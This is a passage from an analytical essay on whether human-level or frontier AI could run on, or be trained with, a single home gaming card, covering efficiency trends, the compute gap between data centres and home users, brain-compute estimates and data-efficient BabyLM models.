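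Osman's forecast will have failed if, at the end of 2027, people with a 5090 still find GLM 5.2 clearly better than the models they can run at home for long coding jobs or for questions that depend on knowing a lot. Knowledge is the likelier weak point. Better training can teach a small model to reason more efficiently, but each separate fact takes up some room in the parameters. A home model could reduce this problem by looking facts up. The densing law may also not hold for agents, because the study tested models before the later training that turns them into agents, and used short tests whose questions had been public for years.

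### Pateder's forecast for an ordinary laptop

Pateder made a bolder forecast in June 2026. In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, he expects a model at the level of Claude Fable 5, which led the Intelligence Index that summer, to run in 16 GB of memory by early 2029. He tracked the scores of frontier models, the best open-weight models and those small enough for a laptop, then extended the trends for machines with different amounts of memory. He assumed that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on benchmarks and that laptops don't improve. His dates are for equal test scores. Equal performance in real work would take another 6 to 12 months, putting a laptop equivalent of Fable 5 between mid-2029 and early 2030.

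The four-month figure looks reasonable for the largest open-weight models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within three points of Fable 5. But Kimi K3 was also the largest open-weight model yet, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes. Most of Pateder's forecast concerns the necessary next step of making such models smaller.

The densing law allows a rough check of Pateder's date. At its rate, the number of parameters needed would halve almost nine times between June 2026 and January 2029, a reduction of about 460-fold. A model with 11 trillion parameters would shrink to 24 billion, which take up 12 GB at 4 bits and leave a quarter of the laptop's memory for everything else. Fable 5's size is secret, but unless it is much larger than 11 trillion parameters, the date fits the law. If parameters halved every six months instead, the same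 reduction would take until late 2030, so Pateder would be right about the direction but nearly two years too early.

Pateder has another reason to think home models will be enough for most people. He noticed no great improvement when he asked Fable 5 about cooking or fitness, because earlier models already answered such questions well. Every task has some level of ability beyond which a smarter model stops helping, and small models reach that level on more tasks as they improve. The argument from the MMLU curve uses the same reasoning and has the same limit. Pateder calls Fable 5 a "gamechanger" for difficult software engineering, and research or cyberattacks may have no such level within reach.

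Both forecasts also depend on companies continuing to give their best models away. Osman worries about this, and argues that open-weight models will last only if businesses spend money on running their own hardware instead of on cloud subscriptions. If the releases stopped, home users could keep the models they had already downloaded, but they couldn't train replacements on their own cards with today's methods.

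## The view that data centres gain as much from any better algorithm

A method that needed far less computation would let home users train their own models. It would also let companies with data centres train better ones, so some researchers doubt that any algorithm could let a home computer match the frontier.

### The access effect and the performance effect

The argument began as one about data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked who would gain if AI needed fewer examples to learn from. They only partly agreed with the obvious answer, which is that small firms would gain because large ones would lose the advantage of owning more data.

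It describes a learner by a curve, p = f(d), where d is the amount of data and p is the trained system's performance. A better algorithm shifts the curve to the left, so that a given performance takes less data and more people can reach it (the access effect). It also shifts the curve upwards, so that a given amount of data produces a better system (the performance effect), which benefits firms with a lot of data too. If everyone has the new algorithm and nothing else changes, whoever had the best system before still has the best one.

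A better algorithm can change the gap between a large firm and a small one, depending on the kind of improvement. Suppose performance rises by one point for every tenfold increase in data, and the large firm has a trillion examples while the small one has a billion. The large firm then leads by three points. An algorithm that makes each example worth ten raises both firms by one point, so the gap stays the same. An algorithm that gives each firm the equivalent of an extra trillion examples, perhaps by reusing knowledge from other tasks, raises the small firm by three points and the large one by only 0.3, so the gap nearly disappears. If an algorithm raises performance more for firms with more data, the gap widens.

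The transformer widened data centres' lead because it saves proportionally more computation at higher levels of performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that such gains may favour large budgets because developers were looking for methods to suit their growing budgets. If so, a search aimed at small computers might find methods that don't favour large budgets.

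Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied the two effects to computation. In their model, performance depends on how much money somebody spends on training:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, f_h is the number of operations the hardware provides for that money, and f_a is the performance the algorithm gets from those operations. Both functions improve over time. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

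The paper describes a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, each trying to train a model with some ability X that requires a certain level of performance. At first none of them can. As efficiency improves, the large investor succeeds first, then the company, and finally the individual, who might be training on a home computer. By then the large investor has newer abilities that neither of the others has. A better algorithm speeds up this sequence without changing the order. If everyone's training became 1,000 times more efficient, a frontier run would still use about 100,000 times as much computation as a gaming card can do in a year.

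Real models show both effects. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The computation behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in algorithms gave only a 7.5-fold gain. Computation explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Efficiency mattered far more at lower levels of performance. The computation needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. But 15% is a very low score and the study leaves out reasoning models, so the 8,000-fold figure can't be assumed to apply to today's abilities.

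### What would shrink the lead

A ceiling on performance would let smaller actors catch up. Pilz and colleagues note that programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more spending can't improve accuracy much. Some ceilings are practical, as when a device only has to recognise a fixed set of voice commands and gains nothing from knowing rarer words.

Data can also run out, which makes a large computing budget less useful. When the paper came out, one forecast was that high-quality text would run out by 2026. Developers have since put more of their computation into reinforcement learning, which relies less on human text. A learner that needed much less data would postpone the shortage, which would help data centres most because they are the ones facing it.

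The model also assumes that everyone has the same algorithms, which depends on whether companies publish them. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Mertens and colleagues estimate that company-specific methods contributed about as much as shared ones to the efficiency gains at the 15% level. Small developers can use published methods without paying for the research, which leaves only the difference in budget, but secret methods make the lead larger than the model predicts.

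Secrecy could also help an outsider who found the new algorithm and kept it to themselves. But to match the effective compute of a frontier run by training on one card for a year, they would need a method 100,000 times more efficient than the frontier's, well beyond the 5,000 to 25,000 times that Byrnes's estimate implies. A method 1,000 times more efficient would give them only a hundredth of the frontier run's effective compute.

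### Abilities with and without an upper limit

A developer can be 100,000 times ahead in computation without being far ahead in ability. In the meek-models formula, the gap in loss eventually closes even though the gap in spending keeps growing. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out which other measures behave like this. They compare two developers whose effective compute grows by factors of a and b each year, with b the larger, and ask whether the difference in their performance, P, shrinks to zero:

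P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0

If P has an upper bound, the difference always vanishes, because both developers approach the same bound and the larger one gets there sooner. If P has no upper bound and grows reasonably smoothly, the difference vanishes only if P grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The log log comes from the exponential growth in both budgets. The logarithm of each budget grows steadily, so on that scale the larger developer pulls further ahead by the same amount every year. The ratio between the two logarithms settles at a constant, so taking the logarithm again gives a constant difference. The two developers can therefore converge only on a measure that grows more slowly than log log C. Very few measures do, since log log C rises by just 0.7 when compute rises from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP. In practice, the larger developer will stay permanently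 ahead on almost any useful measure without an upper bound.

The paper gives the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so in time she will notice less and less difference between a frontier model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Tasks can always get longer, so he will always want the larger model.

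Both engineers could be using the same pair of models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the frontier's horizon has doubled every seven months since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and that a developer on a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their constants give the following results, with 2,000 hours to a working year:

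| Years after GPT-4 | Time horizon, frontier | Time horizon, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 7 working years | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 15 | 2,700 working years | 0.9 working years | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

On one-hour tasks, the small developer goes from 22 points behind the frontier to 27 points behind, then almost catches up. Over the same period, the ratio of its time horizon to the frontier's drops from a third to about a three-thousandth. The paper describes these as stylised estimates, and testing a model on a task of 2,700 working years seems impractical.

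Reliability can also look bounded or unbounded. Tucker and colleagues noted that raising a success rate from 99% to 99.9% seems like a tiny gain, but the average number of tasks a system completes before its first mistake goes from 99 to 999. Fogelson and colleagues estimate what such gains cost. If an answer is T tokens long and L is the model's loss above the floor, the chance of an error somewhere in the answer is roughly L × T. Halving the error rate therefore means halving the loss. Because loss falls as compute to the power −α, that multiplies the training compute by:

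2^(1/α)

With an α of 0.154, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, the factor is about 90, but it is very sensitive to α. Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.093 in their own small transformers, with different data, which would raise the factor to about 1,700.

Real systems seem to have done much better. If a long task fails as soon as one step goes wrong, doubling the time horizon requires halving the errors per step. Frontier models doubled their time horizon every seven months, while their effective compute grew only about fourfold in that time at the paper's growth rates. Halving the errors therefore took closer to 4 times the compute than 90 times, presumably because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning improve reliability in ways that the loss formula leaves out. The frontier still has an advantage, but models built with less compute become reliable sooner than the loss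 formula predicts.

### More copies, running faster and for longer

Even if the new algorithm let one gaming card run a model as capable as any in a data centre, the data centre could still run far more of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That equals the arithmetic speed of over 8 million RTX 5090s.

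Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that even with the models of October 2025, OpenAI could have run the equivalent of about 7 million human workers on the tasks that AI could do. The calculation divides the roughly 19 trillion tokens that GPT-5 produced each day by the number that would match a person's daily work. Nobody knows the second number well, so the 90% range runs from 400,000 to 300 million workers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

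A data centre can also use its hardware to run each copy of a model faster. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), one rack of 72 NVIDIA chips produces about 400,000 tokens per second from a trillion-parameter model by serving many people at once. In an idealised version of the calculation, the rack reaches its highest output at about 870 users. With fewer users, it produces less in total but answers each one faster. The rack reads its memory about 320 times as fast as an RTX 5090, so it can run a copy much faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which a leading company at the end of 2027 runs a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computation.

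This matters in mathematics, for example. OpenAI said in September 2026 that 10,000 of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours (TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026)). A single agent would have needed about 100 years to do the same amount of work. The agents may have had a head start, because researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had used leaked research details (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026)).

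A month later, OpenAI released hundreds more results, most of which took one prompt to one agent (Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens per result. A gaming card generating 133 tokens per second would produce that many in two hours to two days. If the model had fitted on the card, its owner could have obtained one of these results over a weekend. But OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems to get 372 results. At the same number of tokens per problem, the card would have taken between one and nineteen years to work through them all.

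Giving a single model more time helps less and less. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies in which the playing strength of board-game programs levels off as they get more computation per move, and METR's time horizons also show sharply diminishing returns. Running copies on separate tasks avoids this problem. The data centre's most lasting advantage is therefore probably the amount of work it can do, more than the quality of each piece.

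### When "good enough" is all that anyone needs

None of this helps the data centre much where a fixed level of ability is enough. The best chess programs may keep improving indefinitely, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so somebody who only wants to beat people at chess doesn't need a stronger program.

The same can apply to an attacker, since once a model can reliably run a phishing campaign, or guide a novice through the hard steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. A better model in a data centre doesn't make the home model less capable. Byrnes could therefore accept both the access effect and the performance effect and still be right to fear human-level AI on a gaming card.

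Some dangerous abilities may never have needed a data centre. Pilz and colleagues think that tools similar to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, could help develop biological weapons. According to them, AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. An RTX 5090 could do that much computation in two weeks.

How much harm an attacker can do with a home model depends partly on the defender. A home model that can find flaws in software is less dangerous if a stronger model has already found them and people have installed the fixes. A company running millions of copies can also check far more code than an attacker running one. A stronger model may help defenders less in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one.

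## How much computation and memory the brain's abilities require

A gaming card can match a person's abilities only if it has enough speed and memory, and the brain is the only machine known to have those abilities. Byrnes thinks the brain does less computing than one good GPU. His critics think matching it would take a hundred gaming cards or more. Both estimates are for running a mind that has already learned, not for training it.

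The most thorough estimate is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many operations per second would be enough for any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. The true minimum may be much lower. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough but not how few would do.

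### Counting the signals between neurons

The brain has about 100 billion neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre that branches out to many other neurons. The junctions where it meets them are called synapses. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, which determines how much a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith puts most trust in a method that counts these events:

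operations per second = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike at each synapse

Most estimates of the number of synapses in the brain lie between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. A neuron can fire more than 100 times a second, but Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1. Many older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average of 10 or 100. But spikes use energy, and Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation that even 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. With his range, synapses receive between 10¹³ (10¹⁴ × 0.1) and 10¹⁵ (10¹⁵ × 1) spikes a second in total.

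In the simplest model, each arrival takes one operation, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case finer details matter, such as how a spike's effect builds up and fades over milliseconds. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts he consulted, called 100 "pretty pessimistic" in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*. With 1 to 100 operations per arrival, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

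The same range also covers the computation needed to work out when each neuron fires. Its top end allows a million operations per second for each of the 100 billion neurons, enough for a fairly detailed electrical simulation. Learning is one of the biggest uncertainties, but Carlsmith guesses that it fits into the range too. He expects the brain's other chemical signals to add little, because they are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed. Some of his sources imply much higher figures. One research group trained a neural network to imitate a single neuron in detail, and with that much computation per neuron, the whole brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

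### Checks from vision, communication and energy

Another method scales up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, as a detector of edges and motion. Each of the million fibres leaving the eye would need about 100 calculations ten times a second, or 10⁹ calculations a second for the whole retina. The brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons or synapses, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output need about 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as he estimated, and scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ calculations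 a second.

Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith's summary of his report, makes a similar estimate from the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten images a second, the rate at which people can recognise them. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires guessing how much of the visual cortex does similar work and how much better it is than the classifier. Carlsmith calls his guesses "very made-up", and they give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

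A chip also has to move information, so the brain's internal traffic is a clue to its computing power. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, estimated this traffic in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*. A spike timed to the millisecond carries about 10 bits, so he put the brain's short-distance communication at about 10¹¹ bytes per second and its long-distance communication at 10⁹. NVIDIA's V100, an older data-centre chip, moves about 10 times as much over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. If the brain balances communication and computation as the chip does, it performs no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts made a similar comparison with supercomputers and got an estimate at least 100 times higher, so this method doesn't narrow the range much.

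Physics sets a very high limit on how much the brain can compute. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, enough for about 10²¹ ordinary operations on 8-bit numbers. The brain could in theory exceed this limit, because computation can be done while erasing almost no bits. Christiano thinks that would make the brain far more impressive than any other biological machinery, and is very confident that 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities.

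| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain | RTX 5090s with the same arithmetic speed |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.05 to 480 |
| Retina as an edge and motion detector | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 0.005 to 5 |
| Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 48 to 480,000 |
| Visual cortex as an image classifier | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.05 to 1,400 |
| Communication, compared with a V100 | up to 10¹⁴ | up to 0.5 |
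| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 48 to 1,400 |
| Energy limit | at most about 10²¹ | 4.8 million |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. About five RTX 5090s can do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough, and some of the studies he cites find that a synapse holds only a few bits. With 4-bit numbers, one RTX 5090 can do 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would be fast enough by itself. But Carlsmith's figures assume that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, and home computers are short of both.

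### The difference in energy use

If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle estimate, on 20 watts, it does 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. An RTX 5090 at 575 watts does about 3.6 × 10¹¹ with 16-bit numbers and 2.9 × 10¹² with 4-bit numbers, so the brain would be 17 to 140 times as efficient. If the brain does only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it would be 2 to 14 times as efficient.

The card uses much of its energy to move data. Jacob Cannell, who founded the computing marketplace Vast.ai, estimates that fetching one bit from memory a centimetre away takes about 10⁻¹² joules. Chips could already do a low-precision operation with a thousandth of that energy. The brain avoids most of this data movement because each synapse both stores a weight and applies it. Some experimental chips, called neuromorphic chips, are designed to copy this arrangement.

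Byrnes doesn't think energy matters much. A computer that used 1,000 times as much power as the brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, much less than the minimum wage where he lives. This argument works for a company. At home, however, an ordinary wall socket supplies only 2 to 4 kilowatts. That is enough for one card or even three, but a hundred cards would draw over 57 kilowatts.

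### Byrnes's case for a single RTX 4090

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, the top card of the time, could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes researchers have had about three years to improve the method after learning how to build such an AI. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected an AI to need about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to pass a test that Byrnes considers easier.

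His figure for computation comes from the low end of Carlsmith's range. He prefers a count of 10¹⁴ synapses because the higher count comes partly from assuming that every neuron has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He assumes at most one spike per second at each synapse and one operation per spike, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He considers 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper limit, since a programmer who understood the brain's method could write it directly for the chip. He guesses that this might reduce the requirement by another factor of 100, but admits he doesn't justify that number.

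He gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that imitated the console perfectly could barely run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a clock a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using programs that got some details wrong. The computation needed to imitate a machine therefore depends greatly on how many of its details matter, and nobody knows how many matter in the brain.

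For memory, Byrnes originally estimated that an adult has learned no more than about 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 GB. He reasoned that at least a tenth of the cortex stores knowledge that a language model also contains, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, would fit into about 100 GB and contains perhaps 100 times more of this knowledge than any person has. That tenth of the cortex would therefore hold about 1 GB, and the whole cortex about 10 GB. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would give the same total. The RTX 4090 could read all of it 100 times a second.

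In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections to the post. One concerns people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text alone might take up 3 GB after compression, perhaps much more. Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 GB and said that this hardly affected his conclusion. The higher limit does change the hardware needed, because 100 GB is three times what an RTX 5090 can hold.

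A home computer might still manage. Byrnes points out that people often need a hint before they remember something, which suggests that most of a person's knowledge is inactive at any moment. The PC could therefore keep 100 GB in ordinary memory and copy what it needs to the graphics card, at about a sixtieth of a second per gigabyte. Byrnes's other correction is more serious for a home computer because it concerns the memory needed for learning.

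### Why sparse connections are hard for a GPU

Cannell thought memory would be the limit, and had criticised a draft of Byrnes's post for that reason. In a reply under the post, a commenter who appears to be Cannell accepts 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second as the best estimate but denies that a GPU could handle them with 10¹⁴ operations.

The reason is that each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. GPUs reach their advertised speeds by multiplying large, full tables of numbers. To use one this way, a programmer would have to fill in the missing connections with zeros, and the GPU would multiply those too. The reply estimates that this makes the table at least ten times bigger, with 10¹⁵ entries. The GPU would also have to work through the whole table perhaps 100 times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived:

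10¹⁵ entries × 100 steps per second = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

That is 1,000 times Byrnes's figure, and would take about 480 RTX 5090s. Carlsmith's count assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike arrives, and he notes that including computation for every millisecond would raise the total to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸. He regards the wasted computation as an engineering problem, which is probably right in the long run, but someone with a gaming card can't change the design of its chip.

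Skipping the zeros doesn't help with bandwidth. If a GPU has to fetch one byte for each synaptic event, 10¹⁴ events a second require 10¹⁴ bytes a second. The RTX 4090 reads 10¹² bytes a second, so it would take 100 cards, or 56 of the newer RTX 5090s. Christiano's estimate of the brain's short-distance traffic is lower, at 10¹¹ bytes a second, because it includes each spike only once. Each spike reaches about a thousand synapses, so a GPU that copied the brain would have to look up a thousand weights per spike.

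At one byte per synapse, a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would take up 100,000 GB, the memory of more than 3,000 RTX 5090s. Cannell thinks human-level AI will probably need models of about this size. If so, a data centre could spread the cost of that memory over many copies sharing one set of weights, but a home user could not run even one copy.

### Whether a chip has to copy the brain's wiring

Byrnes replies that none of this applies unless the program imitates the brain synapse by synapse. The visual cortex consists of hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling a bit of the visual field. Each patch probably has to learn separately how to detect an edge, whereas a computer can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. The brain may also need many synapses for one fact because it has to use the fact in many calculations, while a chip can look up the same number repeatedly.

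*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) supports this view, arguing that successful machine learning adapts principles it shares with brains to the available hardware, so brains and machines can look very different and both work. Chess is an extreme case. A program that plays far better than any human probably needs fewer than 50 million parameters, compared with about a billion synapses in a honey bee.

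The reply is that the brain's sprawling wiring saves operations, because a large, sparse model can use only the few parameters that matter for each answer, while a compact one has to use them all. If so, compressing the brain's knowledge into 10 GB would increase the number of operations. Byrnes tested this idea on language. He estimated that the language areas, about a tenth of the cortex, do 3 × 10¹² operations in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take, compared with 3 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3 to process a token and learn from it. His GPT-3 figure is too low, since the usual rule of six operations per parameter gives about 10¹². Even with that correction, the brain doesn't seem to be saving any operations. According to the reply, the two are about equal, given the uncertainty.

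Models that run on consumer hardware have since strengthened Byrnes's case. Qwen3.6-27B uses 5.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, about a sixth as many as GPT-3, and is far more capable. It has 27 billion parameters, while a tenth of the brain's synapses would be 10 trillion. It doesn't do everything the brain's language areas do, but it does enough of it that one parameter per synapse looks like a poor guide to the size of a finished model.

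### Knowledge and the capacity to learn

Unlike a finished model, however, people keep learning. According to the reply, the brain's language areas need perhaps 100 times less training data than GPT-3. Their great size may make this possible.

In his other correction, Byrnes admits he had confused the information a learner has stored with its capacity to store more. His example is a model with 100 billion parameters that has trained on a single token, which has enormous capacity but knows almost nothing. He suspects that a good learner uses the spare capacity to keep track of huge numbers of unlikely ideas about the world, in case evidence for one of them builds up. Once learning is over, most of this is noise and can be discarded. That would explain why developers often get a better small model by training a big one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

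Byrnes also thinks that a human-level AI must keep learning while it works, so it couldn't discard its spare capacity. He guesses that updating the unlikely ideas accounts for less than 1% of the brain's synaptic events. If he is right, a program could keep its main beliefs in a small, fast store and rarely access the rest.

But reading 1% of 10¹⁴ bytes each second still means reading 1,000 GB a second. An RTX 5090 could read that much from its own memory, but the spare capacity wouldn't fit there. The connection to the rest of the PC carries only 64 GB a second, so the share read each second would have to be below about 0.06%. The program could perhaps save its experiences and learn from them later. Cannell thinks the brain does something similar when it replays the day's experiences during sleep. The PC would still need up to 100,000 GB of storage, unless a better algorithm needs far less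 spare capacity than the brain has.

The two sides disagree less than it appears from their estimates. Byrnes is probably right that a gaming card is fast enough at arithmetic, or within about a factor of ten, and that a good home PC could hold what a person knows. The case for needing thousands of cards depends on whether learning as well as a person does takes close to the brain's full capacity. Byrnes lists a memory requirement of 10,000 to 100,000 GB among the most likely ways he could be badly wrong.

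Neuroscience is unlikely to settle this soon. Scientists have had a map of all the connections between a worm's 302 neurons since 1986, but according to Carlsmith, nobody had yet built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. A human-level AI that learned on the job would settle it, since anyone with access could check how much memory it used, but by then it would be too late to prepare.

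Researchers could get an earlier answer by taking a model that learns continually, compressing it in steps, and testing each version on a subject it had not been trained on. If a version small enough for a home PC learned the subject from as few examples as the original did, Byrnes's estimate would look right. If the small versions kept their old skills but needed many times more examples to learn new ones, the capacity removed by compression would matter for learning, and Cannell would be right about the memory.

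## Whether learning from less data would also save computation

*BabyBabelLM* (2026), a collection of child-appropriate text in 45 languages, uses the equivalent of 100 million English words to represent the language a person encounters between birth and mastering a native language. The total by adulthood is larger but still modest. A person who took in 50,000 words a day, through several hours of talk and reading, would reach about 330 million by age 18.

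Language models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web pages, holds 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). An open-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens processes about 11 trillion words, between 35,000 and 110,000 times as many as a person hears or reads while growing up. If each word took the same amount of computation under any learning method, a method that needed as few words as a person does would reduce training computation by the same factor, and one gaming card could train a frontier model in one to three years.

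### What the comparison leaves out

Children learn from more than words. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, points out that a child has spent months lifting things before she encounters the word "heavy". The senses also deliver more bytes than the model's training text. If each of the million fibres leaving an eye carries about 10 bits a second, one eye sends the brain nearly 500,000 GB by the age of 18, while the model's 15 trillion tokens take up about 60,000 GB. But one moment's view is almost the same as the next, and people born blind learn to talk and reason well, so most of this visual data can't be essential.

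Evolution also gave the child a head start. Zador and colleagues note that brains evolved together with bodies, so an owl's hearing, for example, suits the shape of its head. The genome is too small to have stored much knowledge, but evolution could pass on a good design for learning, perhaps with some inborn interests such as faces and voices. Hundreds of millions of years of selection were therefore more like the research that produced the transformer than like a training run. The search for the design may have taken an enormous amount of computation, but anyone who has the design can copy it, so a home user wouldn't have to repeat the search.

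A language model also knows far more than any person, including dozens of languages and something about nearly every subject. It needs some of the extra text to learn all this, so comparing word counts exaggerates how much better people are at learning. A fairer test is to train a model on as many words as a child encounters and see what it can do.

### Models that read no more than a child

The BabyLM Challenge has run that test every year since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the latest rules. A model may train on a text of at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. Counting repeats, it may train on ten times that many words in total, which usually means ten passes over the text. Entrants may use a second model to write text or grade answers as a teacher, but its words count towards the limit.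 The rules don't cap computation.

Language models can learn grammar from little text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the 2025 BabyLM contest told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) drew a similar conclusion from the first contest, though they add that the models don't yet learn in the way a child plausibly could. On reading and inference tasks, every 2025 entry did worse than people. BabyLM models also can't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mechanism for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more than a child hears.

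The 2026 scores have the same pattern. On 8 September, the top model on the public Strict-Small leaderboard scored 42.25. This score isn't a percentage of correct answers, because it averages nine measures, including how well the model's predictions match human reading times. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, describe how Qiushi Engine, an AI research system at Zhejiang University, developed the model. The system rewrote training passages in fewer words and used the room this left for other material. In a later stage it hid more of the nearby clues, so that the model had to use information from further back in the text, but this raised the score by only 0.23 points. On the separate tests, the ten leading models in their comparison still scored only 17% to 29% at keeping track of objects that move around, while guessing gives 20%.

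Training on ten times more text helps, but not enormously. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a Strict model that learns how to split words into pieces. It averaged 53.7% on six tests, compared with 49.4% for the same design with fixed pieces and 42.9% for guessing.

Training on images or with a teacher model has not closed the gap so far. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry trained on images beat the organisers' baselines, and that none trained with a teacher beat the best text-only models. The first result is weak evidence against the value of images, because the organisers' image data may have limited the entries' performance.

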